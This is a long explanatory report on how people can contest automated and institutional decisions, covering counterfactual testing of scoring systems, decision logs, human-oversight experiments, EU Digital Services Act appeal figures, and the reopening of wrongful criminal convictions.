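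Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes a testing procedure called counterfactual interrogation. After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the system and could then submit up to 50 altered applications. The system would return a score, a confidence interval and a percentile for each, without revealing its code or training data.

In Stewart's hypothetical example, a 58-year-old engineer named Maria scores 0.42 on a hiring screen with a threshold of 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises her score to 0.71. Replacing the names of older programming tools with newer ones raises it to 0.69. Either result would give her grounds for appeal, as would a change that moved her by more than 15 percentile points. The employer would then have to justify the difference.

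An appeal would not automatically succeed, and it shouldn't. The newer tools might be a real requirement of the job, in which case the altered application describes a candidate with different qualifications. Stewart expects people to dispute which changes should be irrelevant and leaves that decision to whoever hears the appeal. Even so, Maria would have much better evidence than a letter saying that other applicants were a closer match.

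### What Stewart's court cases can show

Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal and regulatory cases from 2012 to 2025, coded by how much evidence about the system the complainants could get. Among the 120 resolved cases, complainants with at least partial access to this evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 (93 percent), while those without access succeeded in 1 of 11. Better explanations made no visible difference among complainants who had access, and all four who had a detailed explanation but no access lost.

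This striking gap is weak evidence of what would happen if more people had access, because lawyers tend to turn down cases they cannot prove, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong. Stewart acknowledges both problems, bases the argument for testing rights on fairness, and does not claim that access causes success.

The coding also has problems. Stewart was the only coder, and in borderline cases recorded partial access if the complainants could make specific, testable claims about the system, so a strong case was more likely to count as one with access. The number of resolved cases without access is 11 in one table, 13 in another and 14 in the full case list. Three of the losses in that group are drivers' claims against Uber and Lyft. According to Stewart's notes, these failed because of arbitration clauses, so more evidence about the software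 might not have helped.

"Success" in this collection also covers far more than reversed decisions, including Amazon's abandonment of an internal recruiting tool and a $650 million settlement over Facebook's use of facial recognition without consent. The cases are useful for seeing how people have challenged algorithms, but they are weak evidence that a rejected applicant with a testing tool would win an appeal.

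### Objections to testing

Companies worry that testing would reveal their trade secrets. Ustun and colleagues mention a crowdsourced attempt to reverse-engineer the credit score of Schufa, a German credit bureau. In response to this worry, Stewart argues that 50 queries would cover less than 1 percent of the possibilities in a typical system with 10 to 50 features.

Letting people test how changes to their data affect their score can reveal a simple formula, though it may not reveal a complicated model. Ana knows that she scored −4. If adding 1 to her income gives −3, the weight on income is 1. Two more tests, one on debt and one on the default, reveal the rest of the formula. A linear score with 49 features would take 49 tests. The bank could protect its formula by returning only "approve" or "refuse", or by having an independent body run the tests.

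Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a deployer that cannot give people what they need to contest a decision should perhaps not automate it. The EU's Court of Justice addressed the conflict between explaining decisions and protecting trade secrets in its 2025 *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment.

The objection that people will game the system is stronger in some cases than in others. If Ana learns that her debt matters and pays some of it off, she becomes a safer borrower and the bank loses nothing. If applicants learn to swap a few words on their CVs, the screen becomes less accurate, although a screen that depends on such words was already unreliable. Stewart points to fair housing testing in the United States, where investigators have sent landlords matched pairs of applicants since 1968 without causing widespread manipulation. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the testers are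 trained and don't stand to gain a home. For fraud detection, where learning to avoid the system is a serious danger, Stewart would allow access only through licensed representatives.

Deployers could also cheat, for example by programming the test version to ignore age while leaving the live system unchanged, much as carmakers have cheated on emissions tests. Stewart proposes unannounced audits and penalties for treating test queries differently from real ones.

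Other people's privacy limits what a person can see. The most natural evidence of unfairness is a similar applicant who got the loan, but showing Ana that applicant's file would expose their finances. Testing invented applicants avoids this problem, but repeated queries can still leak information about the people in the training data. Huang and Grote note that the known protections work only if the number of queries is limited. An applicant could also type in a neighbour's details to learn how the bank would score them. Letting people test only changes to their own file would make that harder, though it would also rule out some useful comparisons.

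Some errors are visible only across many cases, and this objection has the least satisfactory answer. If a model wrongly refuses 10 percent of reliable borrowers in one district and 5 percent in another, nobody can discover this from a single file. Wachter and colleagues concede that large-scale statistics are probably better than individual explanations at finding systematic bias. Amsterdam used such statistics to find the bias in Smart Check. Stewart suggests pooling people's test results and passing suspicious patterns to regulators. This would help, although people who run tests, like people who appeal, are not a random sample.

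Testing also cannot reveal that a rule misstates the law, so a person needs to see the rule itself to find that kind of error. A Robodebt recipient who re-entered the same annual income would have got the same unlawful debt every time.

### The record a deployer should keep

All of these methods depend on information that only the deployer can preserve. In *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025) distinguish systems designed to be challenged, which have built-in logs and a model people can inspect, from opaque systems that rely on audits and complaint channels added afterwards. They also propose a contestability score based on a questionnaire, part of which covers how detailed a system's records are, how long the deployer keeps them and whether the deployer tracks errors. The score may help a company find gaps, but it is a self-assessment, and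 a good score does not guarantee that anyone can reconstruct a particular decision.

A more practical test is whether an outsider could repeat Ana's refusal a year later and find the mistake. That requires at least five things:

| Record | What it should contain | What it would show in Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Every value used, with its source and date | The default, and which database it came from |
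| Model version | The exact model, with any software that matched or prepared the data | Whether a matching program confused the two women |
| Output | The score or label, before anyone acted on it | That her score was −4 |
| Rule applied | The threshold and any legal or policy rule | That the bank required a score of 0 |
| Human action | Who reviewed the case, what they saw, what they changed and why | Whether anyone questioned the default |

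The deployer has to save the inputs when it makes the decision, because databases change. If the credit bureau later deletes the false default, a fresh copy of Ana's file won't show why she was refused. The deployer also has to record the model version, because a newer model might approve her without showing whether the old one was wrong. The entry on human action is the easiest to neglect, but without it a reviewer can't tell whether someone considered the case or just clicked "confirm".

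Stewart proposes that deployers keep these logs for three years and that, if the original model is missing, the reviewer should presume in the affected person's favour. The presumption is sensible, since otherwise a deployer could benefit from losing the evidence. Three years is probably too short. Telangana rejected Bismillah Bee's renewal application about five years after cancelling her card, when a log of the cancellation kept for three years would already have expired.

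## Does a second review correct the first decision?

A good record of Ana's refusal is useful only if someone at the bank reads it and can act on it. The employee who handles her complaint might see the score of −4 and assume that the computer is right. A more sceptical employee might still check only the same file, which contains the same false default. Another might have three minutes for each case, or no authority to change the result, like the assessors in Australian aged care who cannot override their software. All these employees work for the bank, which may be reluctant to admit a mistake.

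These problems need different solutions. Extra time would not help an employee who has the wrong file, and even with the right file, an employee who has to follow the score could not correct the decision.

"Human review" can mean oversight, in which a person checks the software's output before the decision takes effect, or a review after a complaint, in which a person reconsiders a decision that someone disputes. The reviewer of a complaint knows that something may be wrong and may hear why, but may also feel obliged to defend a colleague or an employer. Nearly all the experiments concern oversight, while the best figures on complaints come from online platforms.

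### Experiments on people who check algorithms

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked people to watch the gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a good but imperfect computer aid. When the aid failed to flag an event, its users responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for people who had only the gauges. Many users also followed the aid's advice when the gauges clearly showed it was wrong.

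Experiments on legal decisions have found that an algorithm's advice has a weaker influence on people's judgments. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites a laboratory study by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) asked 554 online participants to predict the risk posed by criminal defendants awaiting trial. Those who saw an algorithm's risk score made better predictions than those who did not, but the algorithm alone did better still, so on balance their departures from its advice made the predictions worse.

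A reviewer who defers to software might defer just as readily to a colleague's note. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and found that participants followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert.

A more serious problem is that people often intervene in the wrong cases. In an online experiment with 292 participants, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova found that people who could adjust an algorithm's recommendations were less likely to adjust the least accurate ones. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a report on a field experiment in college admissions, cites this result as a reason to doubt that oversight corrects errors.

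A high override rate is not evidence of good oversight. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer who overrules 30 percent of all the decisions at random will correct 30 errors and create 270 new ones, which raises the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 340. *Man and machine* reports that judges in recent field studies often override algorithms, and that some judges do better than the algorithm. But it also cites a sentencing study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac in which the defendant's race was one of the factors that predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's advice.

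People can do better when they have information the software lacks. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some incorrect risk scores. The workers who screened calls could compare the score with the caller's account and other records. They were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

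The effort of disagreeing also affects whether reviewers correct errors. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment with 2,784 participants, found that people were more likely to accept wrong AI suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Telangana required officials to justify rejecting Samagra Vedika's finding but not accepting it, which probably also made them more likely to accept wrong findings.

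Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) drew on the earlier research to criticise 41 policies from around the world. Some prohibited decisions made solely by machines, others preserved human discretion, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that people could not do what these policies expected of them, so the policies made faulty algorithms look acceptable and allowed agencies and vendors to blame the human overseer. Green proposed requiring agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and to submit that evidence to public review, before they adopt an algorithm.

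The hotline study suggests that Green's first claim is too strong as a general rule, but the proposal requires agencies to find out whether people fail, so it does not depend on them always failing. Governments have mostly continued with the approach Green criticised. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes a human in the loop as quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in US government.

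The affected person is missing from most of this research. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticises the oversight literature for focusing on the professional who uses the system. Participants in these experiments did not hear a defendant say the file was wrong. The results show how a reviewer may handle a score, but not how much a complaint would help.

### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

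The largest working system of appeals against automated decisions is probably the one that social media companies and online marketplaces run in the European Union. These companies use software to remove posts and products, reduce their visibility and close accounts. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes fixed limits on how fast users can act, programs that find copies of known material, and machine learning models, with people reviewing some cases. A wrongly closed account can cost someone their income, although most of these decisions matter less than a refused pension. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users three steps for challenging these decisions.

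The first is a statement of reasons. Article 17 requires a platform to explain what it restricted, the facts and rule it relied on, whether it used automation, and how the user can challenge the decision. Platforms also send a copy without personal details to a public database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci's *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) covers all 630 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. TikTok labelled 91 percent of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram labelled none that way, although their own summary reports described extensive automated moderation. The database therefore can't reliably show whether a person or an automated system made a decision.

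The second step is an internal complaint. Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives it sufficient grounds. The platform may not decide complaints "solely on the basis of automated means", and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. These rules do not clearly require a person to study every complaint. Software could propose an answer for an employee to approve, which would bring back the risk of automation bias.

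It is hard to check how platforms apply this limit. Facebook received more than 9 million complaints in the first half of 2025, and the median time for a decision on Facebook and Instagram complaints was 0.9 hours. Meta states that its staff work on complaints but does not report how many they decide or how long they spend on each. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, tested the platforms by reporting posts that its lawyers considered illegal. Its *Rights without reach* (2025) found that X answered 88 percent of the resulting complaints within an hour. HateAid suspects large-scale automation at X and TikTok. Fast decisions are consistent with automation, but a person can also review a short post quickly.

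Platforms reverse many decisions after users complain. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions appealed internally. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog analysis of the platforms' own filings, finds a reversal rate of 39.1 percent for the second half of 2025, or 17.7 million full or partial reversals among 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose the results.

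Reversal rates vary widely between companies. TikTok reversed 46.2 percent of the decisions that users challenged, the shopping site SHEIN 93.5 percent, and YouTube 9.6 percent. YouTube may make better first decisions or conduct worse reviews, and these figures don't show which. YouTube also issued about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", more than 90 percent of the total across all the platforms. A company that receives many spam complaints could produce these numbers, but so could one that rejects valid complaints and then counts them as abuse.

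The table, calculated from Meta's report, compares how often automation removed Facebook posts in the first half of 2025 with how often complaints got them restored.

| Reason for removal | Automated share of removals | Restorations as a share of complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99% | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 55% |
| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 77% | 46% |
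| Dangerous individuals and organisations | 71% | 41% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16% |

Except for spam, complaints in these categories succeeded more often where automation had made most of the removals. This is encouraging because it suggests reviewers do not simply defer to the software. But the categories also differ in other ways that could explain the pattern. Nudity, for example, may be easier to judge on a second look than a threat. Reviewers may also be more reluctant to contradict human colleagues than software.

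Across all categories, Facebook users complained about roughly one removal in ten, and 35 percent of those complaints led to restoration. People who complained that Facebook had left up a post they had reported succeeded only about 10 percent of the time. HateAid's complaints to five platforms also mostly failed, with a success rate of 24 percent in 2024 and 7.2 percent in 2025. Its 134 complaints were not a representative sample, and they too concerned a platform's failure to act against someone else.

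The complaint figures also cast doubt on the accuracy TikTok reports for its moderation. According to Trujillo and colleagues, the company reported that its moderation systems had a precision of 97.6 percent, meaning that 2.4 percent of the items they flagged were false alarms. At that rate, the 259 million actions TikTok took on its own initiative in the second half of 2025 would include about 6.2 million mistakes. Yet Maynard's figures imply that TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints in the same period, and many people it wronged presumably never complained. Some reversals may concern older decisions or rejected reports, and not every reversal corrects an error. Still, the two figures are hard to reconcile unless TikTok's systems are less precise than it reported.

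### Taking a platform to an outside body

Article 21 provides the third step, a private dispute body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. The platform pays most of the cost, and users pay little or nothing. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but does not have to follow its ruling. Users can still go to court.

Very few people reach this stage. Maynard counts 14,989 disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints with a known outcome. He also finds that 85.5 percent of the rulings went against the platforms, but that rate probably reflects missing files more than bad moderation.

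Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) explains how this happens. The centre, one of the certified bodies, asks the platform for the disputed post and checks the decision against the platform's own rules. If nothing arrives within 30 days, it may rule for the user by default. Between April 2025 and March 2026 it received more than 24,000 disputes and issued about 10,300 decisions:

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
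|---|---|---|
| Ruled for the user by default | 7,378 | 72% |
| Overturned the platform after seeing the material | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld the platform after seeing the material | 1,193 | 12% |

Users won 88 percent of all decisions, but only 59 percent of those in which the centre could examine the material. The lower figure better measures how often an outsider disagreed with the platform. Like any reversal rate, it isn't an error rate. Campaign groups also submitted many of the disputes.

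In one successful case, TikTok had suspended a Romanian user's account for hate speech. The centre obtained the post that had triggered the suspension and found that it did not degrade anyone from a protected group. It recommended that TikTok restore the post and remove the strike from the account, and TikTok did both.

Most people who lose an account do not get such a review. Closing an account is among the most serious actions a platform takes against a user, and automated systems carried out 97 percent of Facebook's closures in the first half of 2025, most of them apparently aimed at fake accounts. The centre received more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100. Across all platforms, the centre could review fewer than 150 suspensions, and it overturned 35 percent of those. Everyone else got a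 default ruling that was nominally in their favour, but nobody checked whether the suspension was right.

The platforms' compliance is also uneven. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report figures from User Rights, a Berlin dispute body that employs two of them. Outcomes matched User Rights' conclusions in nearly 90 percent of its TikTok cases but only about 13 percent of its Meta cases. Complainants got what they wanted in 69 percent of TikTok cases and fewer than 7 percent of Meta cases. Meta reports a somewhat higher rate for Facebook, where it says it implemented the decisions in 32 percent of disputes in the first half of 2025. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on posts that three civil society groups had reported, and it knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

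### Comparing ways to run a review

An ideal experiment would send the same complaints through several kinds of review and compare the results. None of the experiments or platform figures above come from such a test, so the evidence for each design is indirect.

Reviewers will probably defer less to the first decision if they make their own before seeing it. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making people think before accepting AI advice, including having them commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. In their experiment with 199 participants, these methods reduced overreliance more than simply explaining the advice did, although participants disliked the most effective ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers judge the case independently first and give written reasons whether they agree or disagree,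 and that a sample of agreements be audited to catch rubber-stamping.

A small study in forensic science came closer to testing a second review. Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron (2006) gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the same expert had declared a match years earlier. They falsely told the experts that the prints came from a notorious case of mistaken identification. Four of the five changed their conclusions. Five people are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but the study shows that knowing someone else's verdict can change how even an expert judges the same evidence.

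Blind review would not help Ana, because an employee who scored her application afresh from the same file would find the same default and refuse her again.

An independent reviewer has less reason to protect the institution. The 59 percent overturn rate at Appeals Centre Europe shows that outsiders often disagree with platforms, but independence may not be the reason, because the centre sees a small and unusual selection of cases. Dispute bodies also have their own interests. They earn fees from the cases they attract, and Appeals Centre Europe started with a grant from the trust that funds the Oversight Board, Meta's appeals body.

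Independent reviewers can do little without information and power. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that people need an impartial second look from reviewers who have the access they require and can fix rules as well as individual outcomes. Platforms can withhold material from the dispute bodies and ignore their rulings. An internal reviewer who can see the whole file and restore an account the same day may help more people, even if less impartial.

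Allowing new evidence is the only one of these designs that directly fixes Ana's problem, because she can prove that the default belongs to someone else. It also gives a reviewer something to weigh against the score, as the hotline workers had. At User Rights, the platform receives the complainant's explanation at the start and can change its decision before User Rights rules. Platforms did so in 35.8 percent of completed cases, though the rate ranged from about 2 percent at one platform to more than half at another. They may have changed their decisions because the explanations persuaded them, or because they preferred not to defend a weak decision before an outsider.

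Many internal complaint systems give users less opportunity to explain. The European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's appeals make it hard for people to explain why they disagree or to submit evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denies breaking the law. A review without new evidence can still catch a careless reading of a post, but it is poorly suited to detecting that a record is false.

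The remaining option is to use AI as the second reviewer. Meta announced in January 2025 that it had begun using language models to provide a second opinion on some content before acting, which is oversight rather than complaint handling. AI is cheap enough to check every decision, including those nobody appeals, and it does not get tired. Its usefulness as a second reviewer depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first system.

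Suppose a model wrongly refuses 100 people. A second model with a 10 percent error rate would catch about 90 of those mistakes if its errors were unrelated to the first model's. If it shared half of the first model's mistakes, it would catch only 50. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that their errors overlapped substantially. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

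AI can still make second reviews more efficient when someone can check the results. In a Swedish breast screening trial with about 80,000 women, Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) used AI to decide which scans needed two radiologists and which needed one. Radiologists found slightly more cancers this way than with the usual two readings of every scan, and did 44 percent less reading work. Biopsies could confirm the cancers, but a loan refusal has no equivalent test because the bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

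The safest way for Ana's bank to use AI would therefore be to have it search refusals for possible mistakes and send those cases to an employee, not to let it dismiss complaints on its own.

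## What do innocence projects and conviction review units show about reopening closed cases?

Ana's bank could reconsider its refusal within weeks, while the file is still at hand. Other errors emerge only after every appeal deadline has passed and the institution considers the matter closed. Criminal justice has long experience of reopening such cases, because a wrong conviction can put someone in prison for decades. Most of the reopened convictions did not involve software, but facial recognition has also led police to arrest innocent people, and those cases show how an automated error can get past several human checks.

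### Why appeals miss innocent people

A trial decides what happened, and an appeal mostly checks whether the trial followed the law. Appeal judges work from the written record and rarely hear witnesses. In *Jackson v. Virginia* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a defendant who argues that the evidence was too weak must show that no rational juror could have convicted, even when all the evidence is read in the prosecution's favour. If a sincere witness picked out the wrong man, his conviction will usually survive this test.

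Convicted people must file a separate petition to raise evidence that turns up later, and these petitions have their own restrictions. Since 1996, state prisoners have generally had one year after their appeals end to petition a federal court. In *Herrera v. Collins* (1993), the Supreme Court held that new evidence of innocence alone does not ordinarily justify federal relief. People who plead guilty usually give up much of their right to appeal, yet guilty pleas account for 24 percent of the exonerations since 1989, in which convicted people were officially cleared after new evidence of innocence emerged (Gottlieb, *The Indelible Flaws of Conviction Integrity Units*, 2026).

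Courts have good reasons to protect final verdicts. Witnesses die or forget, victims want the case to end, and a retrial after 20 years may be less accurate than the original trial. But the rules that protect verdicts block good petitions as well as hopeless ones.

Brandon Garrett's *Judging Innocence* (2008), a study of the first 200 people cleared by DNA testing in the United States, gives some idea of how often appeals fail innocent people. Of the 133 whose appeals produced written decisions, only about 14 percent had won a reversal, not much more than in a matched group of other prisoners. The sample understates how often appeals free innocent people, because anyone freed for good on appeal would not have needed a DNA test. Still, the courts were apparently not much better at spotting these innocent people than at spotting legal errors in other prisoners' trials.

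### Three ways around the appeal

Innocence projects are charities and law school clinics that investigate convictions independently of the government. Barry Scheck and Peter Neufeld founded the best-known one, the Innocence Project, in New York in 1992 to use DNA testing. Its staff review about 2,000 requests for representation a year, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025). A project acts as the prisoner's lawyer and keeps the prisoner's secrets, but it has no official powers. If prosecutors refuse to hand over evidence, it has to go to court, which is slow and expensive.

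Conviction review units are part of prosecutors' offices and re-examine convictions those offices won. Dallas County set up the oldest surviving unit in 2007. A unit can open its office's files without asking a judge, and the police usually cooperate. But the unit works for the prosecution, and Gottlieb notes that it can use any evidence of guilt it finds against the applicant, and that some units require applicants to waive confidentiality with their former lawyers or suspend their other legal claims.

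A few governments have created independent commissions instead. The Criminal Cases Review Commission has covered England, Wales and Northern Ireland since 1997, and the North Carolina Innocence Inquiry Commission began work in 2007.

| | Who may apply | Main test | Power to obtain evidence | Who can overturn the conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocence projects | Convicted people whose cases fit the project's area or speciality | Usually a claim of innocence that new evidence, often DNA, could prove | The same as any defence lawyer | A court |
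| Conviction review units | People whom that office prosecuted | Usually new evidence of actual innocence | The office's own files and help from the police | A court, often at the prosecutor's request |
| Criminal Cases Review Commission | People convicted in its three nations, normally after they have appealed | A "real possibility" that an appeal court will not uphold the conviction | Can demand material from public bodies, and from private ones with a court order | An appeal court |
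| North Carolina commission | Living people convicted of felonies in the state's courts | Complete innocence of the crime, with credible new evidence | Subpoenas, sworn testimony and forensic tests | Three judges, who must agree unanimously |

None of these bodies can overturn a conviction itself. Judges have rejected motions that both sides supported, so even prosecutors who admit a mistake may fail to undo it. In 2024, the local prosecutor in Missouri tried to stop the execution of Marcellus Williams because the trial prosecutors had mishandled the DNA evidence. The state's attorney general opposed the attempt, and Missouri executed Williams.

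American units' intake tests vary widely. The Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office's *Special Directive 20-13* (2020) barred its unit from rejecting a case because the applicant had pleaded guilty or was still in litigation. San Diego's unit considers whether the district attorney "loses confidence in the integrity of a conviction", according to the San Diego County District Attorney's Office's *The George "Woody" Clarke Conviction and Sentence Review Unit (CASRU)*. That is a lower bar than proof of innocence, and it suits cases in which the evidence no longer supports the conviction but nobody can show who committed the crime. Houston's unit is stricter, requiring new evidence of actual innocence and, if a witness withdraws their testimony, something else to support the withdrawal.

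### What the reviews have achieved

By April 2026, the National Registry of Exonerations, a database run by three American universities, had recorded 97 exonerations for 2025. This was the lowest total in any of its annual reports since 2013, according to the Charles Smith Blog's *April 14* (2026), which reproduces part of the Registry's report. The number will rise as the Registry learns of more cases, and its total for 2024 has already grown from 147 to 158.

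Forensic Magazine's *Report Records Nearly 150 Exonerations in 2024* covers the original 147 cases. Innocence organisations took part in 53 of them and conviction review units in 62, with both involved in 22. The other 54 people were cleared without either, which typically suggests how much still depends on private lawyers and persistent relatives. The units' share also overstates their role, because the Registry credits a unit that "helped secure the exoneration". Gottlieb found that this can include an office that dropped a case only after fighting the prisoner through every available appeal.

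A few units account for most of the exonerations. Of the 97 units that Gottlieb counted, 45 had never recorded one. New York Focus (2025) spent a year examining the 17 county units in New York and found that nearly half had none, while Brooklyn's had supported 42. It is hard to believe that so many units have low numbers only because their counties convict few innocent people.

Conviction review units seldom publish how many requests they reject. The Los Angeles unit received more than 1,900 requests and reviewed 350 under an earlier district attorney, Jackie Lacey, according to The Appeal. It received another 886 between 2020 and 2023, LAist reports. These figures don't show how many requests it rejected. Las Vegas is a rare exception because the Las Vegas Review-Journal obtained the unit's spreadsheet. The unit had denied all 120 requests from prisoners and all 72 cases that the office's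 appeals lawyers had referred because the prisoner claimed to be innocent.

In Cook County, which includes Chicago, a productive conviction review unit quickly stopped producing exonerations under a new prosecutor. *Exonerations Grind to a Halt Under Chicago's New Prosecutor* (Hinkel, 2025) reports that the unit cleared 248 people under State's Attorney Kim Foxx, more than any other unit in the country. All but 22 had convictions, mostly for drugs, that traced back to one corrupt police sergeant, Ronald Watts. Over the years, the unit also passed over at least 21 people whom courts later cleared of murder.

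Eileen O'Neill Burke replaced Foxx in December 2024. The unit shrank to three lawyers, all career prosecutors from the same office, and it now refuses any case in litigation. *In Chicago, Prosecutors Fight to Keep Exonerated People from Clearing Their Names* (Hinkel, 2026) reports that the unit had not cleared anyone under Burke by the end of April 2026, although she had recently added two lawyers. A later podcast, the Chicago Justice Project's *The Conviction Integrity Unit Under Eileen O'Neill Burke*, says the unit has cleared "almost no one" and attributes the few early cases to work begun under Foxx.

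Burke's office also objects when people whom the courts have already cleared ask for certificates of innocence. In Illinois, an exonerated person needs a certificate to collect state compensation, which is capped at just under $300,000. Excluding the Watts cases, Foxx's office objected to 25 percent of the certificates requested by people exonerated in her second term. Burke's has objected in 82 percent of the cases in which it took a position. Burke is right that a court can throw out a conviction without proof that the person is innocent. But she wants "irrefutable" evidence such as DNA, while the law requires only that innocence be more likely than not, and DNA has featured in only about 12 percent of the county's known wrongful convictions. Judges have still granted nearly all the certificates, but the objections roughly doubled the wait, to almost a year. In May 2026 an Illinois appeals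 court ruled that some exonerated people should get certificates automatically, according to Bolts' *In Illinois, Legislation and a Court Ruling Could Help People Move On*.

The two commissions do not depend on a local prosecutor, but they refer very few cases. The British one has sent only about 3 percent of its applications to an appeal court. Those referrals include the cases of dozens of Post Office branch managers who appeared to have stolen money because of faulty accounting software. Around 70 percent of its referrals succeed, which may mean that it is too cautious. If it referred more doubtful cases, it would lose more of them but probably free more people. North Carolina's commission has received more than 3,000 claims, and fewer than 20 people have been exonerated through it.

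The British commission's worst known failure is the case of Andrew Malkinson, who spent 17 years in prison for a rape he did not commit. By the time he first applied in 2009, tests had found another man's DNA on the victim's clothing. The commission refused to refer his case in 2012 and again in 2020. It referred the case only after a legal charity, APPEAL, obtained new DNA results, and the Court of Appeal cleared him in July 2023. Chris Henley, the barrister who reviewed the commission's handling of the case, concluded in 2024 that the commission could have helped free him almost ten years earlier. The commission's chair and chief executive left in 2025.

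Part of the problem is the "real possibility" test, which makes the Criminal Cases Review Commission predict what the Court of Appeal will do. Parliament created the commission because appeals miss errors, but the test leads it to copy the appeal judges' caution. In 2025 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, provisionally proposed that the review commission should form its own view of whether a conviction is unsafe.

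### Can prosecutors review their colleagues?

Gottlieb argues that the flaws of conviction review units come from their position inside prosecutors' offices. Their lawyers have to judge the work of colleagues, former bosses and the police officers they rely on every day. Levy (2026), in *April 29; National Registry*, quotes the Registry's report that official misconduct contributed to 70 of the 97 exonerations in 2025, so this conflict comes up in most cases. Units almost never send allegations against their own office to an outsider, and some have threatened to withdraw their support unless the defence left the misconduct out of its petition. Two people who ran major units, in Brooklyn and Cook County, were themselves accused of hiding evidence from defendants, and a court upheld the allegations against the Brooklyn prosecutor.

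Gottlieb adds that an ineffective unit can do more harm than no unit. Judges may treat its refusal as further confirmation of guilt, even if it investigated nothing, and a prisoner who has to suspend other claims can lose years waiting. Shawn Williams asked the Brooklyn unit for help for four years. When he went to court, the unit opposed him, although the detective in his case had already been involved in eight exonerations.

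The main defence of conviction review units is that only insiders have the files. Scheck made this argument in 2010, and cases from Houston and Dallas support it. Houston's unit found the clothing that cleared Michael Green after 27 years in prison. Dallas's unit went further and tested old evidence in sexual assault cases whether or not the convicted person had complained. This testing cleared Michael Phillips, whom no appeal system would have found. He had pleaded guilty to avoid a possible life sentence and had already served his 12 years.

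The Registry's figures support both sides. In 55 of the 97 exonerations in 2025, officials had failed to disclose evidence that favoured the defence. Finding such evidence requires searching the government's files, but the people who hold those files are often the ones who did not disclose it.

But the case of Kevin Jackson shows that access and control can be separated. Jackson was serving a sentence for a 2001 murder in Chicago, and the Cook County unit rejected his claim twice. His lawyers then revealed that a prosecutor in the unit was married to the detective whom witnesses had accused of bullying them. Foxx brought in two defence lawyers from Northwestern University to review the case again. They found that the unit had not questioned two key witnesses or asked the detectives how they obtained the witnesses' statements. They concluded that there was an "unacceptably high likelihood"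 that the statements were coerced. An appeals court eventually threw out the conviction, and Jackson went free after 23 years.

One case cannot prove that outsiders are always better, and Malkinson's case shows that an independent body with strong legal powers can also ignore good evidence. Gottlieb's evidence is limited too, because she examined three counties with unusually large scandals, and a unit that did not join an exoneration may never have received the case. Her argument is strongest on conflict of interest and secrecy, because 70 percent of units publish no written procedures and almost none explain their rejections. It is weaker as a case for abolishing the units. Unicorn Riot's *Minnesota Ends Conviction Review Unit With 160 Cases Still Under Investigation* reported that Minnesota had closed its statewide unit, and the applicants did not get a better reviewer. The sensible reform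 is to give independent reviewers the same access to the files that insiders have, without letting insiders block them.

### Wrongful arrests after facial recognition

When police have a picture of an unknown suspect, facial recognition software can compare it with a database of driving licence photos or mugshots and list the most similar faces. An officer picks a candidate from the list and often puts that person's photo in a line-up for a witness. The software has already selected someone who resembles the culprit, and the witness may choose the photo for the same reason, so the line-up is not an independent check. A larger database makes the problem worse because it is likely to contain better lookalikes.

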